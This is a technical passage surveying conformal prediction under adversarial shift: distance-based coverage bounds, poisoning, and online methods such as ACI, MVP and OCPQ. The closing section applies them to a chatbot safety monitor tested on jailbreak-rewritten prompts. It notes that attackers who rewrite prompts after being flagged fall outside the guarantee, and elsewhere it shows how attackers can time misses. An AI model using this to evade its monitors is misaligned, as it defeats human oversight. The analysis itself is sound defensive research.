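The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event:

$$d_{TV}(P,Q) = \sup_A |P(A)-Q(A)|.$$

It also equals the smallest share of cases someone would have to replace to turn $P$ into $Q$. At a distance of 0.05, the attacker can therefore replace 5% of cases with anything.

For a fixed threshold, "the prediction set contains the true label" is an event, so its probability changes by at most the distance $\rho$. Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, average this argument over calibration sets, which gives coverage of at least $1-\alpha-\rho$. This matches the earlier bound for an attacker who alters a limited share of cases. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) adds a version for a single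 calibration set. With 999 calibration examples, a 90% target and $\rho = 0.05$, this version guarantees coverage of at least 80.7% with 95% confidence.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, proved a more general bound that applies to any data, including dependent data and calibration examples from many different sources. Let $Z$ be the list of $n$ calibration examples followed by the test case, let $Z^i$ be the same list after the test case and example $i$ trade places, and let $R(\cdot)$ turn a list of examples into a list of scores. Then

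$$\text{coverage} \;\ge\; 1-\alpha-\frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_{TV}\big(R(Z),R(Z^i)\big).$$

The proof extends the rank argument. With 999 calibration examples, a position in the list of 1,000 scores is "high" if its score ranks above 900. At most 100 positions can be high, and a miss means that the last position, which holds the test example, is high. Swapping the test example with example $i$ puts example $i$ last and changes the probability that the last position is high by at most the distance between the two lists. The probability of a miss is therefore at most the probability that position $i$ is high in the original list, plus that distance. Averaging over all 1,000 positions bounds the probability of a miss by $\alpha$ plus the average distance. If the data are exchangeable, every distance is zero and the bound reduces to the ordinary guarantee.

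This generality makes the bound looser in simple cases. Suppose all examples are independent and only the test case comes from a different distribution, at a distance of 0.05. Swapping the test case with another example then changes the distribution at two positions, so the bound guarantees about 80% coverage, while the direct argument gives 85%.

The bound also covers some poisoning. If an attacker writes 50 of the 999 calibration examples without seeing the others, at most 50 distances are above zero. Each distance is at most 1, so coverage is at least 85%. The actual loss is much smaller, since planting low scores in 50 random positions reduces coverage only to 89.5%.

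Barber and colleagues also let the defender weight calibration examples differently, provided the weights are fixed in advance. Suppose each example gets 1% less weight than the one after it, and attackers switched to a new technique 500 cases ago. If the cases are independent and have followed one distribution since the switch, the coverage loss is at most $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.7 percentage points. If the switch happened just now, the bound guarantees nothing. Barber and colleagues acknowledge that, without further assumptions, no method can guarantee coverage for a test case unlike anything in the calibration data.

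### Tiny changes to every input

A bound based on total variation works well when a few cases change a lot, but it can be useless when every case changes slightly. Suppose every pixel value in the clean images is a multiple of 1/255, and the attacker adds a tenth of that step to one pixel of each image. Every altered image then has a pixel that is not a multiple of 1/255, and no clean image does. The total variation distance is therefore 1, and the coverage guarantee becomes $0.9 - 1 = -10\%$.

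The scores may hardly have changed, but the distance between inputs doesn't depend on the score function.

Measuring the distance between scores therefore makes sense. Angelopoulos and colleagues note in their version of the proof that this distance can't exceed the distance between the examples, because computing scores can only discard information. It can be far smaller. If an attacker adds a watermark that the classifier ignores, the distance between inputs may be 1 while the distance between scores is 0.

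Even when computed on scores, total variation can greatly overstate the possible loss of coverage. Suppose the clean scores vary continuously and an attacker rounds each one to the nearest thousandth. No score moves by more than 0.0005, yet the total variation distance is again 1, because a clean score almost never equals an exact thousandth. Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025) point out in *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* that total variation ignores where two score distributions differ, while coverage depends on a single threshold.

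The Kolmogorov distance, the largest gap between the two cumulative distribution functions, is a better measure here. Coverage is the value of one of these functions at the threshold, so it can't change by more than this gap. In the rounding example, the gap is at most 0.0005 times the highest density of scores. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) proves coverage bounds of this kind and uses them to design an interval with 90% coverage in large samples.

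### Changing how common cases are

A selection attack makes some cases more common without inventing new ones. The earlier density-ratio bound put a fixed cap on how much more common any case could become. An f-divergence puts a price on such changes instead and limits the total:

$$D_f(Q\|P) = \int f\!\left(\frac{q}{p}\right) p \;\le\; \rho .$$

Here $p$ and $q$ are the densities of $P$ and $Q$, and $f$ is a convex function with $f(1)=0$, so cases that are equally likely under $P$ and $Q$ add nothing to the divergence.

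Cauchois and colleagues reduce the worst case to a problem with only two groups. Suppose the threshold covers a share $\beta$ of clean cases and the attacker wants to lower this to $z$. Because $f$ is convex, the cheapest way is to make all covered cases rarer by the same factor, $z/\beta$, and all missed cases more common by the factor $(1-z)/(1-\beta)$. For $f(t) = \tfrac12(t-1)^2$, which gives the chi-square divergence, the cost comes to

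$$\frac{(\beta-z)^2}{2\beta(1-\beta)},$$

so the lowest coverage the attacker can reach is

$$z = \beta - \sqrt{2\rho\,\beta(1-\beta)}.$$

(The paper prints this formula next to $(t-1)^2$, but it belongs to half of that function.)

With $\rho = 0.01$, an attacker can reduce 90% coverage to 85.8%. To keep 90% under attack, the defender needs a threshold that covers about 93.5% of clean cases. With 999 calibration examples, that threshold is the 935th smallest score. The correction doesn't depend on the shape of the score distribution. An attacker would need $\rho$ of about 0.056 to double the frequency of missed cases, which would reduce coverage to 80%.

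This suits an attacker who can only choose among natural cases, but not evasion, because the divergence becomes infinite if even one case in a million is of a kind that $P$ never produces. Cauchois and colleagues allow only functions that grow faster than any straight line, which excludes total variation. *When Environments Shift* (2026) applies the same two-group reasoning to $f(t)=\tfrac12|t-1|$ and gets the total variation bound again, $z = \max(0, \beta-\rho)$.

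Total variation also gives a loose bound when an attacker selects which cases appear. An attacker who at most doubles the frequency of any kind of case can produce a total variation distance of up to 0.5. At that distance, the total variation bound guarantees only 40% coverage, while the density-ratio bound guarantees 80%.

*Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) criticises the f-divergence approach for not distinguishing a change in the inputs from a change in how labels relate to inputs. The paper treats the two separately to get smaller prediction sets. The distinction matters for security because a change in the inputs can often be detected without labels, while a change in how labels relate to them cannot. For example, if spammers start to imitate accountants' emails, emails in that style may look familiar even though more of them are now spam.

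Choosing $\rho$ is difficult for any of these sets. Cauchois and colleagues estimate it from plausible directions of change in the existing data, and describe their procedure as heuristic. The procedure is harder to justify when the change comes from an attacker, who has no reason to stay within the range of past changes.

### Moving every case a little

Unlike total variation, the infinity-Wasserstein distance can be small even if every case moves, as long as none moves far. It is the largest distance between a clean case and the altered case it is paired with, under the pairing that makes this largest distance as small as possible.

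If the distance applies to inputs and the labels stay the same, this describes the attacker from the previous section, who may move each input anywhere within a ball. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies the distance to scores, where it equals the largest gap between the two distributions at any percentile. If no percentile rises by more than $\eta$, adding $\eta$ to the threshold restores coverage. This is the same correction as adding $M$, but it starts from a limit on the whole score distribution.

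Limiting how far inputs move limits how far scores move only if the score function changes slowly. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (2026) bounds the change in coverage by the product of three quantities: how far inputs move, how fast scores change with distance, and the maximum density of the scores. For example, if inputs move by at most 0.1, scores change by at most 0.5 per unit of distance, and the density of scores never exceeds 1.2, coverage changes by at most six percentage points.

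Other papers limit the average movement instead of the largest one, using the 1-Wasserstein distance $W_1$. This gives an attacker more options, because the average can stay small even when a few well-chosen cases move far. Xu and colleagues bound the loss of coverage by $\sqrt{2LW_1}$, where $L$ is the highest density of clean scores.

Suppose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the threshold is 0.90. The attacker raises only the scores between 0.80 and 0.90, which are 10% of cases, to just above the threshold. These scores rise by 0.05 on average, so the average change over all cases is 0.005. Coverage falls by ten percentage points, the largest drop the formula allows.

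Correia and Louizos instead bound the coverage gap averaged over all coverage targets from 0% to 100%. In the same example, this average is only half a percentage point, because the attack has no effect at most other thresholds. The average describes a general change in the data well, but an attacker needs to defeat only the threshold in use.

Their bound has the practical advantage of working without labels. The true label's score must lie between the lowest and highest scores of all the labels, so unlabelled test inputs are enough to put limits on how far the score distribution could have moved. An operator could apply this to a batch of suspicious inputs, although the limits may be loose and describe only the attacks in that batch.

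### Lévy–Prokhorov sets

Many realistic changes combine both kinds. A new camera might alter every photograph slightly while an attacker replaces a few of them completely. Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, handle this with two parameters, $\varepsilon$ for the small movement and $\rho$ for the replaced share. They again pair clean cases $Z$ with test cases $Z'$ as favourably as possible, and require

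$$P\big(\|Z-Z'\| > \varepsilon\big) \le \rho .$$

The paper proves that every permitted distribution can arise in two steps. The attacker first moves each case by up to $\varepsilon$, then replaces up to a share $\rho$ of the cases with anything. Setting $\varepsilon = 0$ gives the total variation set, and setting $\rho = 0$ gives the infinity-Wasserstein set. The attacker can examine each clean case before deciding how to move it, whether to replace it and what to replace it with.

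If the score changes by at most $k$ per unit of distance, a set of distributions over examples with parameters $\varepsilon$ and $\rho$ becomes a set of distributions over scores with parameters $k\varepsilon$ and $\rho$. (The paper adds that any continuous score on a closed, bounded space has such a constant, which isn't quite right, because the square root is continuous between 0 and 1 but infinitely steep at 0.) From here on, $\varepsilon$ is the movement in the score.

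*The worst coverage.* Let $S$ be the clean score of the true label, with cumulative distribution function $F$, and let $S'$ be its partner after the attack. Fix a threshold $q$. If $S \le q-\varepsilon$ and the pair is no more than $\varepsilon$ apart, then $S' \le q$ and the case is covered. A share $F(q-\varepsilon)$ of cases meets the first condition, and at most a share $\rho$ of all cases fails the second. Therefore

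$$P(S' \le q) \;\ge\; F(q-\varepsilon)-\rho .$$

An attacker can reach this limit by raising every score by $\varepsilon$ and then replacing a share $\rho$ of the cases that are still covered with uncovered ones. If the right-hand side is negative, the attacker can reduce coverage to zero. This agrees with the paper's Proposition 3.5.

*The threshold.* To keep coverage at $1-\alpha$, the defender needs $F(q-\varepsilon) \ge 1-\alpha+\rho$. The smallest threshold that achieves this is

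$$q = F^{-1}(1-\alpha+\rho)+\varepsilon,$$

where $F^{-1}$ gives the clean score at a particular percentile. This is Proposition 3.4. The two parameters act differently: $\rho$ raises the percentile, while $\varepsilon$ is simply an amount to add to the score.

Suppose $\alpha = 0.1$, the attacker can replace 5% of test cases, and small movements can raise the other scores by at most $\varepsilon = 0.03$. With 999 calibration examples, the defender takes the 950th smallest score and adds 0.03. If that score is 0.91, the threshold is 0.94, up from 0.85 (the 900th score) in the earlier example. About 950 of every 1,000 test cases have a clean score of at most 0.91. Small movements can't push these scores above 0.94, so the attacker can remove these cases from coverage only by replacing them. Replacing 50 leaves about 900 covered, or 90%.

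If the defender had kept the threshold of 0.85 and 87% of clean scores were at most 0.82, coverage could have fallen to 82%. The higher threshold also enlarges the prediction sets. In the wolf example, the set for the clean photograph grows from {dog, wolf} to {dog, wolf, fox}, because "fox" has a score of 0.90.

The paper's finite-sample results nearly agree with this calculation. Its main theorem gives a guarantee of exactly 90% for the 950th score. A corollary meant to be easy to apply uses the 951st, which is one position higher than necessary.

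Once $\rho$ exceeds $\alpha$, no finite threshold is enough, because the attacker can replace more cases than the method may miss. A remark in the paper gives the largest clean score as the threshold for this case, but the example beside it correctly shows that the required threshold has no upper limit. The cautious threshold against poisoning of 50 calibration examples was also 50 positions higher, so a defender who expected both attacks would need the 1,000th smallest score, and there are only 999.

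The guarantee holds even if the attacker chooses a distribution from the set after seeing the threshold. Aolaritei and colleagues assume that the test score is independent of the calibration scores, but the inequality for worst-case coverage holds at every threshold.

Like ordinary conformal prediction, the method guarantees coverage on average over calibration sets. Long and colleagues strengthen this guarantee to hold for at least 95% of calibration sets, or any other share the user picks. In the example, their formula requires the 989th score plus 0.03. An exact binomial calculation lowers this to about the 961st.

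### Choosing the two parameters in practice

Aolaritei and colleagues tested their method on MNIST handwritten digits and on ImageNet. They added random noise to every pixel and changed between 1% and 5% of the test labels to a neighbouring class. Ordinary conformal prediction lost more coverage as the changes grew. Their method stayed at or above the 90% target, and so did the chi-square method, for which they had tuned $\rho$ separately in each setting. Their method's prediction sets were similar in size to the chi-square method's on ImageNet and considerably smaller on MNIST.

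The experiment directly determined the replaced share, but not the movement parameter. Multiplying the pixel noise by a proven limit on how fast the score changes gave a very loose bound, so the researchers multiplied the noise by 2 instead, which worked on their data. At the strongest noise level, this raised the score cutoff for including a label by 2. Because the score is minus the natural logarithm of the label's probability, the minimum probability for including a label was divided by about 7.4, which would lower a minimum of 15%, for example, to 2%.

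A multiplier that works for random noise does not guarantee coverage under noise an attacker has designed. In the linear example from the previous section, an attacker could raise the score about 55 times as much as a typical random change of the same length. A defender who wants a guarantee against evasion still needs a proven limit on how much an attacker can raise the score, which can come from smoothing, verification or a Lipschitz network.

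The third experiment used photographs of wild animals from automatic cameras, with new locations in the test set. Nobody knew which differences counted as small movements and which as replacements. Several combinations of the two parameters reached 90% coverage, and the best of these gave sets of about seven of the 182 classes, but finding them required labelled photographs from the new locations. Long and colleagues likewise assume that the defender knows the limit on the shift in advance. They suggest that it could come from prior knowledge or extra validation data, but a defender can't learn from either how far a future attacker will go.

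### A finite list of distributions

A defender may have examples of several specific kinds of attack but no meaningful distance. *Multi-Distribution Robust Conformal Prediction* (Yang and Jin, 2026) studies a setting where the defender has a separate calibration set for each of $K$ known sources, such as hospitals, but can't tell which source a test case comes from.

The method calibrates each source separately and returns the union of the resulting prediction sets. If the test case comes from source 3, the set calibrated on source 3 contains the true label with probability at least 90%, and adding labels from the other sets can't remove it. The guarantee also holds for any mixture of the sources, even if the proportions are unknown.

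When every source uses the same score function, taking the union of their prediction sets is the same as using the highest of their separate thresholds, the earlier remedy for two types of attack. Yang and Jin also allow a different score function for each source. This can make the union large if the sources favour different answers, so they train a single score that gives more weight to the sources that are hardest to cover. In experiments with satellite images and medical data, the resulting sets were often almost as small as those for a single source.

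Xu and colleagues offer a less cautious method for numerical predictions when the data come from an unknown mixture of sources. They train the model to make the sources' score distributions more alike. On six data sets, their intervals were 37% smaller on average than those of a worst-case method, but a coverage gap of 3.2% remained.

In the security version, source 1 might be clean cases, source 2 cases altered by one known attack, and so on. The mixture guarantee holds against attackers who change how often they use each attack, but not against one who looks at each case before choosing which attack to use on it. As with fixed perturbations, coverage can be 90% under every fixed mixture and still be zero against this attacker.

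The defender can close this gap in two ways. One is to calibrate each source at an error rate of $\alpha/K$, because the share of cases that fail under at least one attack is at most the sum of the shares that fail under each. With ten attacks and a 90% target, each set would need 99% coverage. The other is to run every attack on every calibration example and keep the highest score, as Carlevaro and colleagues do. This usually gives smaller sets, but it requires the attack programs, whereas Yang and Jin's method needs only labelled cases that someone has already attacked.

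A list of known attacks is a reasonable model when attackers reuse tools they can't easily modify and when they can't tell in advance which tool will work on a given case. Spam campaigns that run on purchased software may come close to this. The model is much less suitable for jailbreaks, because anyone can rewrite a prompt and try again.

### How the three guarantees relate

Worst-case coverage is a special case of distributional coverage. Suppose $\mathcal{Q}$ contains every distribution that an attacker can produce by moving inputs within the perturbation set without changing the labels. If, in 90% of cases, the prediction set contains the true label after every permitted alteration, then coverage is at least 90% under each of these distributions. An attacker who always submits the alteration with the highest score for the true label produces one of these distributions. If the prediction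 set still contains the true label after that alteration, it does so after every other permitted alteration too, so coverage under this distribution equals worst-case coverage.

Sets based on other distances don't give this result. A total variation or f-divergence guarantee may fail when every input moves slightly. Worst-case coverage handles small movements, but it may fail when an attacker replaces cases or selects those where coverage can be broken. A Lévy–Prokhorov guarantee on the inputs includes worst-case coverage for movements up to $\varepsilon$ and also allows for some share of the cases being replaced.

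Either of the other two guarantees implies probabilistic coverage if the random perturbation stays within the limits that guarantee allows. The converse fails because probabilistic coverage accounts for only one distribution of perturbations.

| | Worst-case coverage | Probabilistic coverage | Distributional coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is random | The calibration set and the clean test case | The calibration set, the clean test case and the perturbation | The calibration set and the test case, which comes from the attacker's distribution |
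| What the attacker chooses | Any permitted alteration, separately for each case | Nothing | Any distribution in the set |
| What the defender must know | The perturbation set, and how far an alteration can raise a score | The distribution of the perturbation | The type and size of the permitted shift, or labelled examples from every listed source; for movements of inputs, also how fast scores can change |
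| Which attacks remain | Selecting breakable cases; larger alterations; poisoning | Any deliberately chosen perturbation; selection; poisoning | Any attack that produces a distribution outside the set; poisoning |
| What it implies | Probabilistic coverage for noise within the perturbation set; distributional coverage if the attacker can only move inputs within that set | Neither of the others | Worst-case coverage if the set includes every permitted way to alter inputs; probabilistic coverage if it includes the noisy distribution |

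## Long-run coverage on adversarial sequences

Each guarantee in the last two sections holds only if the attacker is limited to a distance, a share of cases or a list of distributions. Online conformal prediction seems to need no such limit, because its coverage guarantee holds for every sequence of cases, even one that an attacker writes while watching the prediction sets. The proof doesn't use exchangeability. This doesn't contradict the earlier results, because the guarantee bounds the share of misses over a long run of cases, not the chance of a miss on any one of them.

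### Adaptive conformal inference

The best-known online method is adaptive conformal inference (ACI), which Gibbs and Candès (2021) introduced in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*. Cases arrive one at a time, and the operator learns each true label after issuing the prediction set. The target error rate $\alpha$ stays fixed, but a working error rate $\alpha_t$ determines the threshold for case $t$, which is the calibration score at percentile $1-\alpha_t$. After each case, the working rate changes:

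$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{err}_t).$$

$\text{err}_t$ is 1 after a miss and 0 after a hit, and $\gamma$ is the step size. With a 10% target and a step size of 0.005, which Gibbs and Candès used in their experiments, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.0045 and a hit raises it by 0.0005, so nine hits offset one miss. If the working rate drops below 0, the prediction set contains every label, and if it rises above 1, the set is empty.

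The proof has two steps. The first shows that the working rate always stays between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$. No single update is larger than $\gamma$, so a rate between 0 and 1 can't move more than $\gamma$ outside that range in one step. If the rate falls below 0, the set contains every label, so the next case must be a hit, which raises the rate. If it rises above 1, the next case must be a miss, which lowers it.

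Second, adding up the updates over $T$ cases cancels all the intermediate values:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t - \alpha \;=\; \frac{\alpha_1-\alpha_{T+1}}{T\gamma}.$$

With a starting rate of 0.1, the numerator on the right is at most 0.905 in either direction. The miss rate is therefore within 0.905/5, or 18.1 percentage points, of its target after 1,000 cases, and within 1.8 points after 10,000.

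The bound is this wide because it also covers miss rates that are too low. An attacker who wants misses can raise the miss rate by much less than the bound allows. The numerator is largest when the final rate is $-0.005$, which gives 0.105, so ACI's misses exceed a tenth of the cases by at most 21, however long the sequence. The miss rate is therefore at most 2.1 percentage points above 10% after 1,000 cases and 0.2 points above after 10,000.

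Gibbs and Candès tested ACI on data that changed naturally, not on attacks. They predicted the volatility of four stocks, which they chose from 12 because a fixed working rate clearly failed on them. ACI's coverage over two-year windows varied no more than it would if each prediction missed independently with 10% probability. With a fixed rate, coverage for the mortgage company Fannie Mae fell sharply during the 2008 financial crisis.

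### Where the misses fall

The guarantee doesn't limit which cases the method misses. Suppose 1% of payments are fraudulent and the fraudsters can make the prediction set omit the label "fraud" every time. ACI then has a long-run miss rate of 10% overall, with misses on about 9% of honest payments and 100% of fraudulent ones. As with the selection attacks described earlier, the average doesn't show how often the method fails on the group that matters.

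An attacker can also choose when the misses happen. Suppose the attacker supplies every case and can make its score as low or high as necessary. The attacker starts with 1,000 very easy cases, all hits, which raise the working rate from 0.1 to 0.6, so the threshold falls to the 40th percentile of the calibration scores. The attacker then switches to hard cases and gets 134 misses in a row before the sets include every label. Over all 1,134 cases, the miss rate is only 11.8%.

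The cancellation argument also works for any stretch in the middle of the sequence. With a step size of 0.005, the number of misses in a stretch can exceed a tenth of its length by up to 202. A larger step size lowers this limit, but Gibbs and Candès warn that it also makes the sets fluctuate more between too large and too small.

Later methods try to control performance over shorter periods directly. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023) uses a loss that penalises thresholds for being too high or too low, and compares its method's loss in every window of time with that of the best fixed threshold for that window. Keeping the difference small should help a method recover faster after a change. But Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) note in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* that a low loss doesn't by itself imply coverage.

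### Correct averages from useless sets

A method can meet the long-run target the same way it can meet marginal coverage, by mixing full and empty sets. For a 90% target, it returns all labels nine times, then the empty set once, and repeats. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) includes a method of this kind as a baseline and describes it as having "perfect validity but practically useless set predictions".

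Liang, Ren and Chen (2026), in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, distinguish the gap between average coverage and its target from the average size of the gap in individual rounds. In this example, average coverage is exactly 90%, so the first gap is zero. But coverage is ten points too high in nine rounds out of ten and 90 points too low in the other, so the average gap per round is 18 points.

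Their own method keeps the second gap small by recalibrating when it detects an unusual run of hits or misses. It assumes independent cases. If the distribution of scores changes $N$ times in $T$ rounds, the average gap is at most of order $\sqrt{(N+1)/T}$, up to logarithmic factors. This works well for occasional changes, but the bound stops shrinking as $T$ grows if attackers change technique in a fixed share of rounds.

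Guaranteeing coverage for each case against an unrestricted attacker is as hopeless as guaranteeing exact conditional coverage. The prediction set would have to contain, on average, at least 90% of all possible values, as Srinivas (2025) explains in *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees*.

Srinivas also shows that guaranteeing short intervals can force extra misses, even when coverage only has to hold on average. If a method never returns an interval more than $\mu$ times as long as the best fixed interval chosen with hindsight, then on some sequences it must exceed the target number of misses by a factor of order $\ln(1/w)/\ln\mu$, where $w$ is the shortest length considered, as a share of the full range. For $\mu = 5$ and $w = 1/1000$, this factor is about 4.3, ignoring a constant. Methods like ACI avoid these extra misses because they don't guarantee short intervals.

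Bastani, Gupta and colleagues (2022) show how wide ACI's intervals can get in *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction*. They ran ACI on 5,283 scores that rose steadily from 0 to 0.5, so a threshold taken from past scores would have missed every time. ACI stayed close to 90% coverage, but mostly by returning the widest possible interval. If the scores are prediction errors, its intervals had an average width of 1.84 out of a maximum of 2, while intervals just wide enough to cover every value would have averaged 0.5. An attacker can therefore make the prediction sets useless while the coverage guarantee still holds.

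Enforcing the long-run average too strictly can also make coverage less stable when nobody is attacking. If a method has exactly a 10% chance of missing each of 10,000 independent cases, the number of misses has a standard deviation of 30. About a quarter of the time, the method would exceed the expected 1,000 misses by more than the 21 that ACI allows. ACI therefore has to correct for chance variation as well as real changes, which keeps its coverage fluctuating.

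Gui and colleagues find that a method can satisfy the long-run constraint on every sequence and still come about as close to 90% coverage in each round as ordinary conformal prediction does on independent data, if the allowance grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{T}$, the same rate as random variation. Under any stricter allowance, the smallest achievable gap from 90% coverage in an average round shrinks more slowly as the sequence gets longer, or doesn't shrink at all.

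Their method runs ordinary conformal prediction and overrides it only when the next case could break the constraint. It returns all labels if another miss would break the constraint, and no labels if another hit would. For a 90% target and an allowance of $0.5\sqrt{t}$ after $t$ cases, 25 hits at the start force the 26th set to be empty. An attacker who can submit easy cases could therefore predict when the method will deliberately miss, and perhaps control the timing.

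### Subgroups and threshold levels

Bastani and colleagues designed a method, MVP (multivalid prediction), that rules out the trick of mixing full and empty sets. The user lists subgroups of inputs, which may overlap, and divides the possible thresholds into levels, such as 40 equal ranges between 0 and 1. Coverage must be close to the target for every combination of subgroup and level that occurs often enough. The trick violates this requirement because the full sets all use thresholds in the highest level, where coverage is 100% instead of the target 90%.

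MVP keeps a running tally for each combination of subgroup and threshold level. The tally is positive if coverage has been too high and negative if it has been too low. For a new case, MVP adds up the tallies of the case's subgroups at each level, giving more weight to large deviations. It then looks for two neighbouring levels whose totals have opposite signs, and picks at random between a threshold just below their shared boundary and one exactly on it.

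The two thresholds give almost the same prediction set, but they determine which level's total records the result. MVP sets the probability of using each threshold so that the expected effects on the two totals cancel, whether the case is a hit or a miss. No total can then grow quickly, even if the attacker has seen all the earlier rounds.

The argument fails if the score lands between the two thresholds, so the proof assumes the attacker can't concentrate scores in a very narrow range. The defender can enforce this by adding a little random noise to the scores.

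In experiments, MVP performed well where ACI had trouble. On the rising sequence, its intervals had an average width of 0.53. Bastani and colleagues also took 20 years of returns for one stock and defined 20 overlapping groups of trading days, with different amounts of added noise. MVP's coverage was close to 90% in every group, while ACI's was close to 90% overall but fell short in most of the smaller groups, sometimes by 10 to 20 points.

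The proven bound is much weaker than these results. With 20 groups and 40 levels, it guarantees coverage within ten points of the target only for combinations of group and level that have occurred more than 500 million times. Bastani and colleagues believe the bound depends so heavily on the number of groups and levels because of their analysis rather than the method.

Ramalingam, Kiyani and Roth (2025) extend ACI to subgroups more directly in *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction*. Each subgroup has its own number, and the threshold for a case is the sum of its subgroups' numbers. After each case, the method updates those numbers much as ACI would. In their experiments, coverage reached its target faster than with MVP. However, the method doesn't guarantee coverage at each threshold level separately.

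Both methods' guarantees are still averages over the cases within each subgroup or combination. If a combination occurs 1,000 times, about 100 of those cases can be misses, and an attacker may be able to choose which ones. The user must also list the right subgroups in advance. A subgroup of "attacked cases" would be ideal, but MVP can only use subgroups whose members can be identified before it makes the prediction.

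### Missing and false labels

These methods also depend on feedback about whether each prediction was a hit. Wang and colleagues analysed online conformal prediction when some of this feedback is wrong. If an attacker makes misses look like hits in 5% of all rounds, the paper's bound allows a long-run miss rate of up to 15.5% for a 10% target. Of the extra 5.5 percentage points, 5 come from the false feedback and 0.5 from the threshold drifting in the wrong direction.

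Random errors have the opposite effect, because there are many more hits than misses to misreport. If each report has a 5% chance of being wrong, ACI keeps the reported miss rate at 10%, but the true rate is about 5.6%. Wang and colleagues' first remedy is to ignore reports that can't be true, such as a reported miss for a set that contains every label.

In other applications, many labels never arrive. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) studies a setting where the operator learns the true label only if the prediction set contains it. Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026) go further in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*. In each round, their method either returns a prediction set or asks for the true label, but not both, so the operator never finds out whether any particular set contained the true label. This resembles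 a safety monitor that handles most prompts to a chatbot automatically and passes a few to a human reviewer.

The OCPQ algorithm chooses from a fixed list of $K$ thresholds. In each of $T$ rounds, it queries the label with probability $T^{-1/3}$, and each query shows how every threshold on the list would have done. In the other rounds, it picks a threshold at random, favouring those with the best estimated record. A threshold scores 0 if its prediction set misses the true label and between $\beta$ and 1 if the set contains it, with higher scores for stricter thresholds. The user chooses $\beta$.

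This reward links performance to coverage. The most lenient threshold includes every label, so it always earns $\beta$. If OCPQ's average reward is at most $r$ below that of the best fixed threshold, it must be at least $\beta - r$. No hit earns more than 1, so coverage is also at least $\beta - r$. Skalse and colleagues bound $r$ in expectation, which gives

$$\text{expected coverage} \;\ge\; \beta - \frac{2\sqrt{\ln K}+1}{T^{1/3}}.$$

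Queries count as misses here, because the user gets no prediction set.

OCPQ was tested on WildGuardMix, a collection of prompts labelled as safe or as belonging to one of 13 risk categories. The test used two streams, one of 8,584 ordinary prompts and one of 6,404 prompts rewritten to get past a safety filter. The underlying classifier had been trained only on ordinary prompts. On separate test data, it classified 78.5% of ordinary prompts and 59.1% of rewritten ones correctly.

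For streams of this length and six thresholds, the guaranteed coverage is about 18 percentage points below $\beta$ for the ordinary prompts and 20 points below for the rewritten ones. Since $\beta$ is at most 1, the guaranteed coverage is at most about 82% for the ordinary prompts and 80% for the rewritten ones. A 90% guarantee would take about 50,000 rounds.

Measured coverage was well above the bound. These are the results for the rewritten prompts with $\beta = 0.75$:

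| Thresholds on the list | Guaranteed coverage | Measured coverage | Average set size (of 14 labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 54% | 77.6% | 5.75 |
| 64 | 48% | 72.1% | 2.99 |

About 5% of the rounds were queries, so coverage was roughly four points higher among the prompts that received a prediction set. ACI returned smaller sets than OCPQ at similar coverage. Skalse and colleagues describe the difference as surprisingly small, given that ACI received every label and OCPQ received only about 350 to 420 per stream.

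However, the experiment doesn't test an attacker who responds to the system. Skalse and colleagues ran the two streams separately and shuffled each one. Within a shuffled stream, any few hundred labelled prompts are exchangeable with the rest, so ordinary conformal prediction calibrated on them would also have had valid coverage. The experiment therefore mainly shows that OCPQ can learn a good threshold from few labels.

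The theorem has a similar limitation. It covers an attacker who knows the classifier, the algorithm and the target, but the attacker must fix the whole sequence before the first round. The guarantees for ACI and MVP don't have this restriction. Skalse and colleagues leave adaptive attackers for future work. Rewriting a prompt after the monitor flags it is a common way to attempt a jailbreak, and the theorem doesn't cover it because the user is adapting to the monitor's output.
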